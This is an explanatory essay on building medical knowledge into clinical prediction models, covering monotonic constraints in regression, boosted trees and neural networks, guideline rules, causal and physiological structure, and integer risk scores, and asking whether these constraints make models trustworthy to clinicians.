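# Building medical knowledge into the structure of clinical prediction models, and whether it makes them trustworthy

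## What does it mean to constrain a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as death within 30 days, the return of a cancer or an unplanned readmission to hospital. Doctors use the estimate to help decide, for example, whether to order a biopsy or send a patient home. Some models are simple enough to calculate on paper, while others combine thousands of small decision trees and need a computer. Researchers publish many of these models. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that found 606 models related to covid-19 and another that found 263 in obstetrics, and warns that the published studies often have severe methodological flaws.

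To build a model, researchers collect records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and a computer searches for the formula that best fits those records. This search is called training. A structural constraint narrows the search by restricting the model's form. People set the constraint before or during training instead of learning it from the data. For example, they may require that predicted risk never falls as a tumour's stage rises, or limit the model to five facts about each patient.

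### A worked example

Logistic regression is the traditional method for building such models. The Mayo model, which estimates the chance that a lung nodule (a round or oval spot of up to 3 cm) is cancer, shows how it works. Its builders fitted it to 419 patients whom the Mayo Clinic in the United States had evaluated in the mid-1980s. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, give the formula:

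x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoking + 1.3388 × previous cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

Smoking history, previous cancer, spiculation (spiky edges) and a position in the upper lobe each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a 60-year-old smoker who has never had cancer and has a smooth 10 mm nodule in the upper lobe, age contributes 0.0391 × 60 = 2.346, smoking 0.7917, diameter 1.274 and position 0.7838. These add up to 5.1955, and subtracting 6.8272 leaves x = −1.63.

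The number x is the log-odds of cancer, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. The formula p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ) converts log-odds to a probability. Here eˣ is about 0.196, so the odds are roughly 1 to 5 and the probability is about 16%. If the nodule had spiky edges, x would rise by 1.0407 and the probability would rise to 36%. For a patient already at 88%, the same increase in x would raise the probability only to 95%. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, but their effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting probability.

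This form is already quite restrictive, because each extra millimetre adds 0.1274 whether the nodule measures 5 mm or 25 mm and whether or not the patient smokes. But it doesn't determine whether each coefficient is positive or negative. In an unusual sample of patients, the fitting could have produced a negative coefficient for previous cancer, and a history of cancer would then have lowered the predicted risk. Preventing this requires a monotonic constraint, which is a rule that predicted risk may never fall (or never rise) as one feature increases and all others stay fixed.

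More flexible methods don't assume straight-line relationships. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and a neural network passes the data through layers of simple calculations. Both can fit bends, jumps and interactions that a plain logistic regression misses, but their formulas tend to be too complex for anyone to understand by reading them.

### Good predictions and readable ones

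Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. If every patient who has the outcome is paired with every patient who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Mayo model had an AUC of 0.83 in the patients used to fit it and 0.80 in 210 other patients from the same clinic.

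Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 16 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 16% will turn out to have cancer. A model can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation when the estimate reaches 10%. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a woman with a 90% risk would get an estimate of 0.9% and be recommended the less extensive operation. The oncology guide *Beyond AUC* therefore advises against clinical use of any model that has a high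 AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit, meaning that it doesn't improve decisions once false alarms are counted against it.

Both measures summarise a whole group of patients, and neither shows how a model arrived at one patient's prediction. A model can do well on both and still treat a danger sign as protective for some people. A doctor could spot this in the Mayo formula by checking which coefficients are positive and which are negative, but this is impossible with a black box. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or for a proprietary one, even if it is simple.

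People often explain black-box models post hoc, with a separate account of what the trained model did. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Rudin objects that such an account cannot always match the model, because if it did, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

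Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's prediction does not identify the model's medical errors or correct them. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026), a study of bladder cancer recurrence, describes a patient with a high-grade tumour. An unconstrained model lowered this patient's predicted risk by 0.6 percentage points because of the grade, the opposite of what clinicians would expect. An attribution can show that reduction, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise that it goes in the wrong direction, and then someone has to change the model.

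### What counts as a constraint

Rudin would rather restrict the model from the start. On her definition, an interpretable model is usually one whose builders have restricted its form, either to make it useful to somebody or to make it respect what is already known about how the field works, such as a monotonic effect, a causal relation, additivity or a physical law. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into an optimisation problem. Among all the models f in some family, find the one that will

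minimise [average loss of f + C × interpretability penalty of f], subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

The loss measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. The constraint is hard, so the search rejects any model that violates it. The penalty is soft, so a model that violates the preference is penalized but still allowed, and the number C sets how heavily it is penalized.

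The difference has practical consequences, as a glucose model shows. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, trained a neural network to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes (a level, not a probability) together with a small physiological equation. In the equation, glucose drifts back towards a personal operating level, active insulin lowers it and carbohydrate raises it:

dG/dt = −k(G − G₀) − S × insulin + c × carbohydrate

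Here G is glucose, G₀ the operating level and k the speed of return. Zhang and colleagues did not allow S or c to go below zero, so in the equation insulin cannot raise glucose and carbohydrate cannot lower it. But the final forecast comes from the network, which was only penalised during training for disagreeing with the equation. When the researchers added insulin to the inputs at high glucose, the forecast fell or stayed the same in a median of 85% of cases. When they added carbohydrate at low glucose, it rose or stayed the same in a median of 100%. A hard constraint on the network itself would have prevented the forecast from ever moving in the wrong direction.

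Constraints also differ in how much of a model they make understandable. Rudin describes a spectrum from lightly constrained models, such as one that must increase as a single variable increases, to fully transparent models, where a reader understands how all the variables relate to each other. A model made of thousands of trees, with a monotonic constraint on cancer stage, belongs near the light end because it is too complex to read, even though the constraint is guaranteed to hold. The Mayo formula belongs near the transparent end, but its form doesn't guarantee the direction of any variable's effect, so a formula like it could be readable and still contradict medical knowledge.

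Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field. Sparsity, a limit on how many features or terms a model uses, helps with tables of patient data but makes little sense for photographs, where a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds that a model is interpretable to a particular audience, and treats the formal conditions for this as an open question. In medicine, the audience might be a statistician who has a week to study the model or a nurse who has half a minute.

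Six kinds of constraint matter for clinical models. Some encode medical knowledge, while others meet a need of the people and places that will use the model.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Risk never falls (or never rises) as a feature increases | Predicted survival never improves as cancer stage rises | Medical knowledge |
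| Sparsity | The model uses few features or terms | A checklist of five findings | The setting: memory, time, available tests |
| Whole-number points | Each finding earns a small whole number | 4 points for high blood pressure | The setting: bedside arithmetic |
| Additivity | The log-odds are a sum of separate effects of one or two features each | One curve for age, another for blood pressure | Mostly the reader's need to inspect one effect at a time |
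| Rules | The prediction follows if–then statements | If the patient is over 70 and has had a stroke, predict high risk | Knowledge if the rule comes from a guideline; otherwise the reader's need |
| Causal or physiological structure | The model respects a known mechanism or treatment effect | Insulin lowers glucose | Medical knowledge |

One model often combines several of these constraints. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for sleep apnea that is sparse, additive and whole-numbered. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a normal weight scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is above the cut-off of 1, so she screens positive. The causal knowledge built into a model can also be imprecise. In *Hybrid² Neural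 ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) gave their glucose model only a ranking of treatment effects, on the grounds that experts may know which intervention has the larger effect without knowing how much larger it is.

The origin of a constraint affects how it can go wrong. A direction constraint rests on a medical belief, and if that belief is false, the model will make errors that more data cannot correct. A limit of five features doesn't rest on any belief about the body, though it can discard useful information. A model may even need such a limit to be usable. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of prognostic models for multiple sclerosis in which 44 of 75 relied on predictors unlikely to be measured in primary care or standard hospital settings.

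### Three claims for constraints

People who recommend constraints claim that they make predictions more reliable, let people check a model, and earn clinicians' trust. These are three different claims, though they often appear in the same sentence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The argument for reliability starts with the fact that data alone leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network and a gradient-boosting model on the same records to predict survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival to stay level or fall as cancer stage rises, other things equal, but both models broke this pattern, in different ways. Vallon and colleagues attribute such failures partly to underspecification, where many different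 models fit the data equally well but behave differently. Medical knowledge can rule out some of these models, which should help most when records are few or noisy. In *Medical-informed machine learning*, Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024) add the ethical argument that no error is acceptable, however rare, if a known rule could have prevented it. However, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) prefers interpretable models for high-stakes use but warns that the classical ones can oversimplify when effects are highly nonlinear or interact in complex ways.

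Sparsity, points and additivity make a model easier for people to check. A reader of a short formula can compare each effect with medical knowledge and notice an absurd one, such as the protective effect of asthma in a well-known pneumonia model. Short formulas also reduce clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if a form has more than 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of a typing error, over half of all completed forms will contain at least one error. A direction constraint on a large black box removes one fault but leaves the rest of the model as hard to inspect as before.

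The claim about trust concerns the clinician's state of mind. Sirocchi and colleagues write that clinicians trust and value accurate models less when the models cannot explain their predictions, and *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) calls transparency "essential for building trust". Rudin and colleagues say, more carefully, that interpretable models permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", since a doctor who can read a model may well decide that it is a bad one.

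This caution rests on the difference between trust, which is a user's attitude to a model, and trustworthiness, which is whether the model deserves that trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define both in terms of a "contract", some stated behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of behaving that way. Users trust the model if they believe it will, and accept the risk that it won't. Either can exist without the other. If doctors trust a program because its screens look polished, making its predictions worse would not lower their trust. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, and one can test for it by degrading the model on purpose and seeing whether trust drops.

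Too much trust in a model leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Hospitals need appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of 18 experts noted that undeserved trust in a risk model could make outcomes worse. Yet 30 of the 82 works that *Between map and maze* reviewed treat trust as a set of attributes of the system and its surroundings, and explainability and transparency are among those they cite most. On that view, a constraint could count as raising trust even if no one had asked clinicians whether they trusted the model.

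How far a constraint can make a model trustworthy depends on the contract. If the contract is that predicted risk never falls as stage rises, a hard monotonic constraint guarantees it for every patient. But no restriction on the model's form can guarantee that it will rank new patients correctly, or that 16 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 16% will have the outcome, because both also depend on the patients. The Mayo formula is equally easy to read in any country, but Du and colleagues report that its AUC was only 0.653 in a Chinese population.

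## How is medical knowledge written into a model?

The simplest thing a doctor can tell the builder of a model about a feature is which way it should move the risk. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a manual page for a widely used boosting program, gives the formal definition. A model f is increasing in a feature x if

f(x₁, …, x, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ) whenever x ≤ x′,

where all the other features have the same values on both sides. For a decreasing constraint, the sign between the two predictions becomes ≥. Because ≤ includes equality, a model that ignores tumour stage altogether satisfies an increasing constraint on stage. The constraint rules out the wrong direction, but it doesn't force the model to use the feature.

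### Sign limits in regression

In logistic regression, a direction constraint limits the sign of a coefficient. For example, the builders of the Mayo formula could have required its coefficient for previous cancer to be at least zero. The computer still searches for the coefficients that fit best, but only among those with allowed signs. If the builders constrain only one coefficient this way and its best-fitting value would otherwise be negative, the search sets it to exactly zero. The feature then drops out of the formula, and the other coefficients adjust.

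Constraining the sign of a feature's coefficient is enough only if each feature appears once. Suppose the log-odds contain 0.5 × stage − 0.01 × stage × age. The coefficient of stage is positive, as required, but the total effect of one extra stage is 0.5 − 0.01 × age, which is negative for anyone over 50. The builder then has to constrain this total effect over the full range of ages.

### Boosted trees, step by step

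Each small tree in a boosted model sends a patient through a series of splits, such as "is the stage above 1?", until the patient reaches an end point, called a leaf. The model adds that leaf's value to the patient's log-odds. To grow a tree, the training program tries many possible splits and keeps the one that improves the fit most. Debian's *split_evaluator.h*, a file in XGBoost's source code, contains two mechanisms that enforce the required direction of a variable's effect during this search.

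The first rejects splits that run the wrong way. Take an invented example with 80 cancer patients, for each of whom the model currently predicts a 50% chance of recurrence. If we leave out some technical settings, the value of a leaf is

(actual recurrences − expected recurrences) / sum of p(1 − p),

where p is each patient's current prediction. A candidate split puts 40 patients with a lower stage on the left and 40 with a higher stage on the right. The model expects 20 recurrences on each side, and the sum of p(1 − p) is 40 × 0.25 = 10. If 24 lower-stage patients had a recurrence and only 16 higher-stage patients did, the leaf values are (24 − 20)/10 = 0.4 on the left and (16 − 20)/10 = −0.4 on the right. The split would improve the fit, but a higher stage would lower the predicted risk. XGBoost gives such a split a score of minus infinity, so the search never picks it.

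Now suppose 12 lower-stage patients and 24 higher-stage patients had a recurrence. The values are −0.8 and 0.4, which are in the right order, so the program accepts the split. But it then splits each side further, which can undo the order. Suppose 10 of the lower-stage patients smoke and 7 of those 10 had a recurrence. A further split on smoking would give them a value of (7 − 5)/2.5 = 0.8, while higher-stage smokers still have 0.4. A smoker's predicted risk would then fall if their stage rose. Comments in scikit-learn's *test monotonic contraints*, a test file from another machine-learning library, give this as the reason that ordering the two sides of each split isn't enough.

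The second mechanism prevents later splits from breaking the constraint. Whenever XGBoost accepts a split on a constrained feature, it takes the midpoint of the two sides' values, here (−0.8 + 0.4)/2 = −0.2. After that, no leaf on the left may have a value above −0.2, and no leaf on the right may have a value below it. XGBoost therefore reduces the lower-stage smokers' value from 0.8 to −0.2.

This is sufficient because, if two patients differ only in stage, no single tree can give the higher-stage patient a lower value. The two follow the same path through the tree until a split on stage separates them. After that, the lower-stage patient must end up at or below the midpoint, and the other at or above it. If no split separates them, they share a leaf and get the same value. Adding the trees together preserves this order, and so does converting log-odds to probability. The guarantee therefore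 covers every possible patient, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. In the example, 70% of the lower-stage smokers had a recurrence, but a value of −0.2 corresponds to a predicted risk of 45%. A cap of 0.4 would also have preserved the order and allowed a prediction of 60%. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) makes this objection to LightGBM, a rival program that used the same rule. Its method instead caps each leaf at the actual values on the other side of the split and updates the caps as the tree grows. In the paper's illustration, some points have a true value of 0.7. The midpoint rule assigns them 0.45, a fast version of the new method 0.5, and a slower version 0.7. The practical gain was small, though. In a boosted model, later trees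 can correct much of one tree's error. On a census dataset, the paper's best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point.

The software also limits which features a builder can constrain. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison of three boosting programs on credit data, applies constraints only to numeric features, because categories have no natural order. A cancer stage is a label, so a builder has to convert it to a number before constraining it. In the prostate cancer study, Vallon and colleagues converted the ten tumour stages from cT0 to cT4 into the numbers 0 to 9.

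### Neural networks

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it and passes the result through a fixed curve, which in most networks never slopes downwards. If no weight is negative, raising an input can only raise the unit's output or leave it unchanged, and this remains true through any number of layers. To keep the weights positive, the builder can let training adjust an unrestricted number w and use eʷ as the weight. If a feature should lower the risk, the builder reverses its sign before it enters the network.

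*MonoNet* (Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) constrains only part of a network that sorts immune cells into 20 types from measurements of 13 surface proteins. Three ordinary layers turn the proteins into eight intermediate features, and monotone layers connect those features to the cell types. Increasing an intermediate feature therefore always raises the score for a given cell type or always lowers it. Training sets this direction from the data, without a biologist specifying it.

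This guarantee doesn't extend to the proteins, because the layers that process them are unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues had to interpret that half of the model post hoc. For example, they compared the cells that activated the fourth intermediate feature most with those that activated it least, and found that it responded to low levels of the protein CD3 and high levels of CD45RA. If a clinician wants predicted risk to rise with a laboratory value, the constraint would have to cover every step from that value to the output.

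Some directions are true by definition. The probability that a patient is still alive cannot rise as time passes, so a predicted survival curve must never go up. Danks (2023), in *Constrained machine learning methods for biomedical data analysis*, built a neural network constrained to produce only such curves. No future study could show this constraint to be wrong, whereas new evidence could overturn most of the directions that come from medicine.

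### Who chooses the directions

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* took the directions of its constraints from published documents. It constrained seven features of bladder cancer patients, including tumour grade, number of tumours and age, using the risk tables of the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) and the risk groups of the European Association of Urology. Anyone can check these choices against the sources, but a published risk system covers only the features its developers studied.

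Vallon and colleagues instead surveyed clinicians, asking how an increase in each feature of prostate cancer patients would change the probability of survival if all the others stayed the same. Five clinicians replied. A feature became a candidate for a constraint if a majority agreed that an increase would always help or always harm, and the team then discussed the candidates with its main clinical collaborator. They constrained nine features, all in the direction of worse survival, including age, the stage measures and the level of PSA, a blood marker. The rest, including those on which the clinicians were split, stayed unconstrained. The team had considered searching the literature for each feature but expected this to take too long.

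Leaving a disputed feature unconstrained is sensible, because the model then learns its effect from the data. But a majority of five can be three people, and clinicians who trained in the same tradition may share the same mistake. The survey question is also hard to answer from experience. Doctors rarely meet two patients who differ only in PSA, so part of the effect they report may come from things that usually accompany a high PSA.

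Bohr, Altstidl and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective*, suggest treating knowledge differently according to how well established it is. They distinguish formal knowledge, such as textbook facts and guideline thresholds, from experimental findings that still lack consensus and from the insight of experienced professionals. They propose representing experimental findings as soft rules with a confidence score. A penalty suits these rules because strong data can override it, whereas a hard constraint would enforce a doubtful finding as if it were certain.

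### What a direction constraint leaves open

The guarantee applies only if everything else stays the same, which rarely happens in real patients. According to the comments in scikit-learn's test file, a constraint on one feature guarantees nothing about two patients who also differ in another.

A correlated feature can therefore bring back the forbidden pattern. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each extra stage, as its constraint requires, but subtracts 0.4 for each step up in the hospital's own risk group, which is based partly on stage. A patient who moves up one stage will often move up one risk group too, which changes the log-odds by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Predicted risk then falls because the disease got worse, even though the model satisfies its constraint. A direction test, which makes one feature worse at a time and checks whether predicted risk falls, would also miss the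 problem because it holds the risk group fixed. For this reason, the bladder cancer researchers removed composite features that contained stage or carcinoma in situ (a flat, high-grade form of the disease). This deals with obvious copies, but many items in a medical record, such as the number of clinic visits or the drugs prescribed, carry some information about how ill the patient is, and a builder can't remove them all.

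Risk does not always move in one direction as a measurement rises. Both too little and too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm, so risk is lowest in the middle and rises on both sides. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, 20 of the 100 with low potassium die (20%), as do 32 of the 800 with a normal level (4%) and 25 of the 100 with a high level (25%). A model whose predicted risk can never fall as potassium rises cannot reproduce these rates. Its best fit gives the low and normal groups the same risk, (20 + 32)/900 = 5.8%, which is less than a third of the real risk for patients with low potassium. Blood pressure poses a similar problem, because high pressure damages arteries over the years, while very low pressure in an acutely ill patient can mean shock.

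XGBoost's manual shows the same effect with simulated data that follow a wavy upward trend. The unconstrained model reproduces the waves, while the constrained model keeps the trend but flattens the waves, even though they are real. For potassium, a builder can replace the raw value with two features, the distance below the normal range and the distance above it, and require predicted risk to rise with each. This works if the builder notices that the risk is U-shaped before choosing the constraint.

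### Rules from guidelines

Much medical knowledge doesn't take the form "more of this is worse". Guidelines often combine conditions, and a builder can apply such a rule before training, during it or afterwards. Sirocchi and colleagues tried all of these on one dataset, the records of 768 women from the Pima, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. The task was to predict which women would receive a diagnosis of diabetes within five years. Two of the forms of knowledge they used were these rules:

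- If body mass index is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, predict diabetes.
- If body mass index is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100, predict no diabetes.

To apply the rules during training, they changed a neural network's loss so that errors counted four times as much for women whose outcomes the rules predicted correctly. Errors for women whom the rules got wrong or didn't cover kept their normal weight. The change therefore pushed the network to agree with the guideline only where the guideline was right. To apply the rules after training, they discarded any of the network's predictions that contradicted the rules.

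The study tested eight ways of adding knowledge, each against a similar model without it. In the table, recall is the share of women with diabetes whom the model identified.

| What Sirocchi and colleagues added | Accuracy without → with | Recall without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical cut-offs in place of raw values | 0.712 → 0.688 | 0.664 → 0.632 |
| Missing values filled in from a causal graph | 0.713 → 0.720 | 0.639 → 0.641 |
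| Removal of a feature that the graph made redundant | 0.762 → 0.770 | 0.680 → 0.693 |
| A published formula for insulin sensitivity | 0.721 → 0.719 | 0.642 → 0.650 |
| Extra weight in training where the rules were right | 0.764 → 0.754 | 0.597 → 0.721 |
| The two rules as the first splits of a tree | 0.713 → 0.695 | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Network and rules combined | 0.765 → 0.759 | 0.598 → 0.668 |
| Predictions that contradict the rules discarded | 0.767 → 0.779 | 0.603 → 0.647 |

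The table supports a narrower conclusion than Sirocchi and colleagues' claim that the integrated models often outperformed purely data-driven ones. Only discarding predictions raised accuracy significantly, partly because it left out 5.5% of the predictions, so some women got no answer. The extra weight in training clearly improved recall, and the network's accuracy on the women whom the rules handled correctly rose from 90% to 97%. But its precision, the share of its diabetes predictions that were right, fell from 0.690 to 0.632. Simply giving more weight to all women with diabetes would probably produce a similar trade-off, but the study did not compare the two. The clearest advantage appeared with little data. On random samples of 200 women from the dataset, the network alone did much worse, while the combination of network and rules performed about as well as before.

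The rules were also weaker than one might expect of a guideline. They applied to 35% of the women and were right for about three-quarters of those, or 26% of all the women. Part of the reason may be that 126 mg/dl is the usual diagnostic threshold for fasting glucose, while this dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual threshold is 200. Sirocchi and colleagues found several conflicting guidelines, most of them in free text, and chose this one because earlier researchers had already turned it into logic, although it was neither the latest nor the most complete. Discarding every prediction that contradicts the rules guarantees agreement with them, but how useful that is depends on how good the rules are.

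A penalty can also encode knowledge that is too coarse. In *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) used the records of 812 patients in Helsinki with myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, to train a neural network that predicts death within five years. They added a penalty to the loss. In one version, the penalty grew as the network's predictions moved away from those of a logistic regression on two features, age and a blood enzyme. This network was about as accurate as one without the penalty. In another version, the penalty pulled each patient's predicted risk towards the average for that patient's disease stage, and accuracy mostly fell as the researchers gave the penalty more weight. This is unsurprising, because 595 of the 812 patients were in stage 2, so the penalty pushed almost three-quarters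 of them towards the same prediction. Age was the second most important feature without the penalty but fell as low as twelfth with it.

When several rules apply to the same patient, the builder must also decide which one the system follows. *EndoGov* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients with endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) into risk groups. Its builders turned European guidelines into 12 rules that a computer can execute and gave each a priority number. If more than one rule matches, the system follows the one with the lowest number. A mutation in the gene POLE, which usually goes with a good outlook, has priority 1, and an abnormality of the protein p53, which usually goes with a poor one, has priority 2, so the system follows the POLE rule when a tumour has both. Each rule links to the guideline passages behind it, so a doctor can look up the reason. If none of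 the specific rules matches, the case goes to an AI agent that acts as chair, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Causal graphs and biological pathways

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diabetes study, arrows ran from age, family history, pregnancies and excess weight to diabetes, and from diabetes to the results of the glucose and insulin tests. Skin-fold thickness was connected to diabetes only through excess weight. If this is correct, adding skin-fold thickness to a model that already includes body mass index should not improve its predictions. Sirocchi and colleagues removed the feature, and performance hardly changed. The data alone would not have suggested removing it, because every feature in the dataset was significantly correlated with diabetes.

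They also used the graph to estimate missing insulin measurements, which made up almost half of the total. A common alternative is to insert the median. For three women with a high body mass index, a strong family history and either high glucose or many pregnancies, the median was a low insulin level. The graph gave medium to high levels, which are more plausible for such patients. The improvement in predictions was not statistically significant. Removing a feature guarantees that the model cannot use it directly, but the arrows in the graph may still be wrong.

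Biologists have more such diagrams in databases of pathways, which are groups of genes that work together in the cell. A builder can wire a neural network to match them. Each input is a gene, each unit in the next layer is a pathway, and a gene connects to a pathway only if the database lists it as a member. With 1,000 genes and 100 pathways, an ordinary layer has 100,000 connections. If each gene belongs to two pathways, only 2,000 remain. Vallon and colleagues cite one such model, P-NET by Elmarakeby and colleagues, which classifies prostate cancers by whether they have become resistant to treatment. The model is attractive because its inner units have names, so a researcher can examine which pathways influenced a prediction.

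It is less clear that the biology improves the predictions. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compared biologically wired networks with random versions that had the same number of connections. The biological networks did no better than the random ones, and some did worse. The density of connections that the pathways imposed was not the best one either. So if a pathway network beats a fully connected one, it may be because it has fewer connections to fit, not because they are the right ones. This also weakens the case for reading meaning into the named units. The wiring ensures that a gene can influence the prediction only through its listed pathways, but it doesn't determine whether that influence raises or lowers the predicted risk.

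### Physiological equations

For some processes, physiologists can write down equations for how the body changes over time. The difficulty is that the equations alone often predict poorly, so builders add a learned part, and the learned part can cancel the physiology. Zou and colleagues studied this with blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. They use a simple equation to explain the problem:

dG/dt = −aG + bx + c

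Here G is glucose, x is the rate at which carbohydrate enters the blood, and a, b and c are positive. In an invented example, a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 3, with glucose in mmol/l, carbohydrate in grams per hour and time in hours. Without food, glucose settles at 6, because −0.5 × 6 + 3 = 0. If carbohydrate then enters at 20 grams per hour, glucose starts to rise at −3 + 2 + 3 = 2 mmol/l per hour, and at 40 grams per hour it starts to rise at 4. Because b is positive, eating more can never lower the glucose forecast.

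A learned correction added to the right-hand side can capture what the equation leaves out. People with type 1 diabetes usually take insulin, which lowers glucose, when they eat. Because insulin and carbohydrate nearly always appear together in the records, their effects are hard to separate. If glucose in the records typically falls by 1 mmol/l per hour after a meal of this size, training may set the correction for carbohydrate to −3. The total is then 2 − 3 = −1, which fits the records well. The equation is still in the model and b is still positive, but the model now forecasts that food lowers glucose. That forecast would be dangerous for someone about to eat without taking insulin.

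Zou and colleagues observed this error in a model that kept only the diagram of which quantity affects which and learned everything else. They simulated the same person eating no carbohydrate, 50 grams and 100 grams, and the model predicted the highest average glucose for no carbohydrate. They also tested whether a range of models could pick which of three interventions would have the largest effect, a task where random guessing is wrong 67% of the time. Most of the hybrid and black-box models did no better than guessing, even though the hybrids generally predicted glucose more accurately than an equation alone or a black box alone.

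A monotone network would prevent the error, but Zou and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive. They added a second term to training instead:

total loss = (1 − α) × prediction error + α × causal error

The causal error measures how badly the model ranks simulated interventions whose order experts already know. With α = 0.1, the model correctly predicted the highest glucose for 100 grams. Because the causal error is a penalty, it makes the correct ranking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It does this only for the kinds of intervention the researchers included.

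*PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) joins the two parts more loosely. It runs a physiological simulation of the patient and passes the simulated quantities to a neural network as extra inputs, which makes training easier because the computer doesn't have to adjust the simulation and the network together. But the network can give these inputs little weight or combine them in ways that contradict the physiology, so this design offers the weakest guarantee of the three.

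### Constraints from language models

Language models are trained on text that includes clinical guidelines, so builders have begun to ask them for rules and even whole models. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), the agents propose rules for a clinical score. Their instructions list "hard constraints", but these cover the answer's format, the variable names and a minimum AUC. The medical requirements are softer. The agents should prefer round thresholds that are meaningful to clinicians, such as a heart rate of at least 100, and a separate prompt has a language model judge, as a clinical expert, whether each rule is plausible. Passing this check amounts to one more expert opinion, and the judging model may have the same blind spots as the model that proposed the rule.

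Telling a language model which way a feature may move the prediction works well but not perfectly. In *Talking Trees* (2025), researchers asked GPT-5 to build decision trees in which certain features could only raise or only lower the prediction. They scored the trees from −1 to 1, where 1 means no violations and 0.9 means violations in 5% of cases. The scores were close to 1 on every dataset. LightGBM with monotonic constraints scored exactly 1 because it enforces the constraints. A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a builder who needs a guarantee can use it only to propose the directions, have clinicians review them, and let a boosting program such as LightGBM enforce them.

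## How is a model kept simple enough for a clinician to read?

To make a model readable, builders have to restrict its form much more than a direction constraint does. They mostly use either integer scores, which a nurse can add up without a computer, or additive models, which a doctor reads as a set of curves on a screen. Rudin and colleagues recommend scores for fairly clean tables of data when people need to memorise the model, and additive models for continuous measurements and large collections of medical records.

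### Why rounding a regression works badly

Doctors used integer scores long before computers could optimise them. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the items and points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) lists the risk as 1.9% for a total of 0 and 18.2% for a total of 6.

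The other traditional method is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which rounding turns the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first feature loses its extra weight and three features disappear. The coefficients are usually distorted before rounding too, because builders penalise large coefficients during training to limit the number of features, and this shrinks the useful coefficients along with the useless ones.

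Some builders multiply all the coefficients by the same number before rounding, so that the largest becomes, say, 5. This roughly preserves the ranking of patients, but it makes the predicted risks badly wrong if the builders then use the points directly in the logistic formula. Raising a coefficient from 1 to 5 changes the factor by which it multiplies the odds from e¹ ≈ 2.7 to e⁵ ≈ 148.

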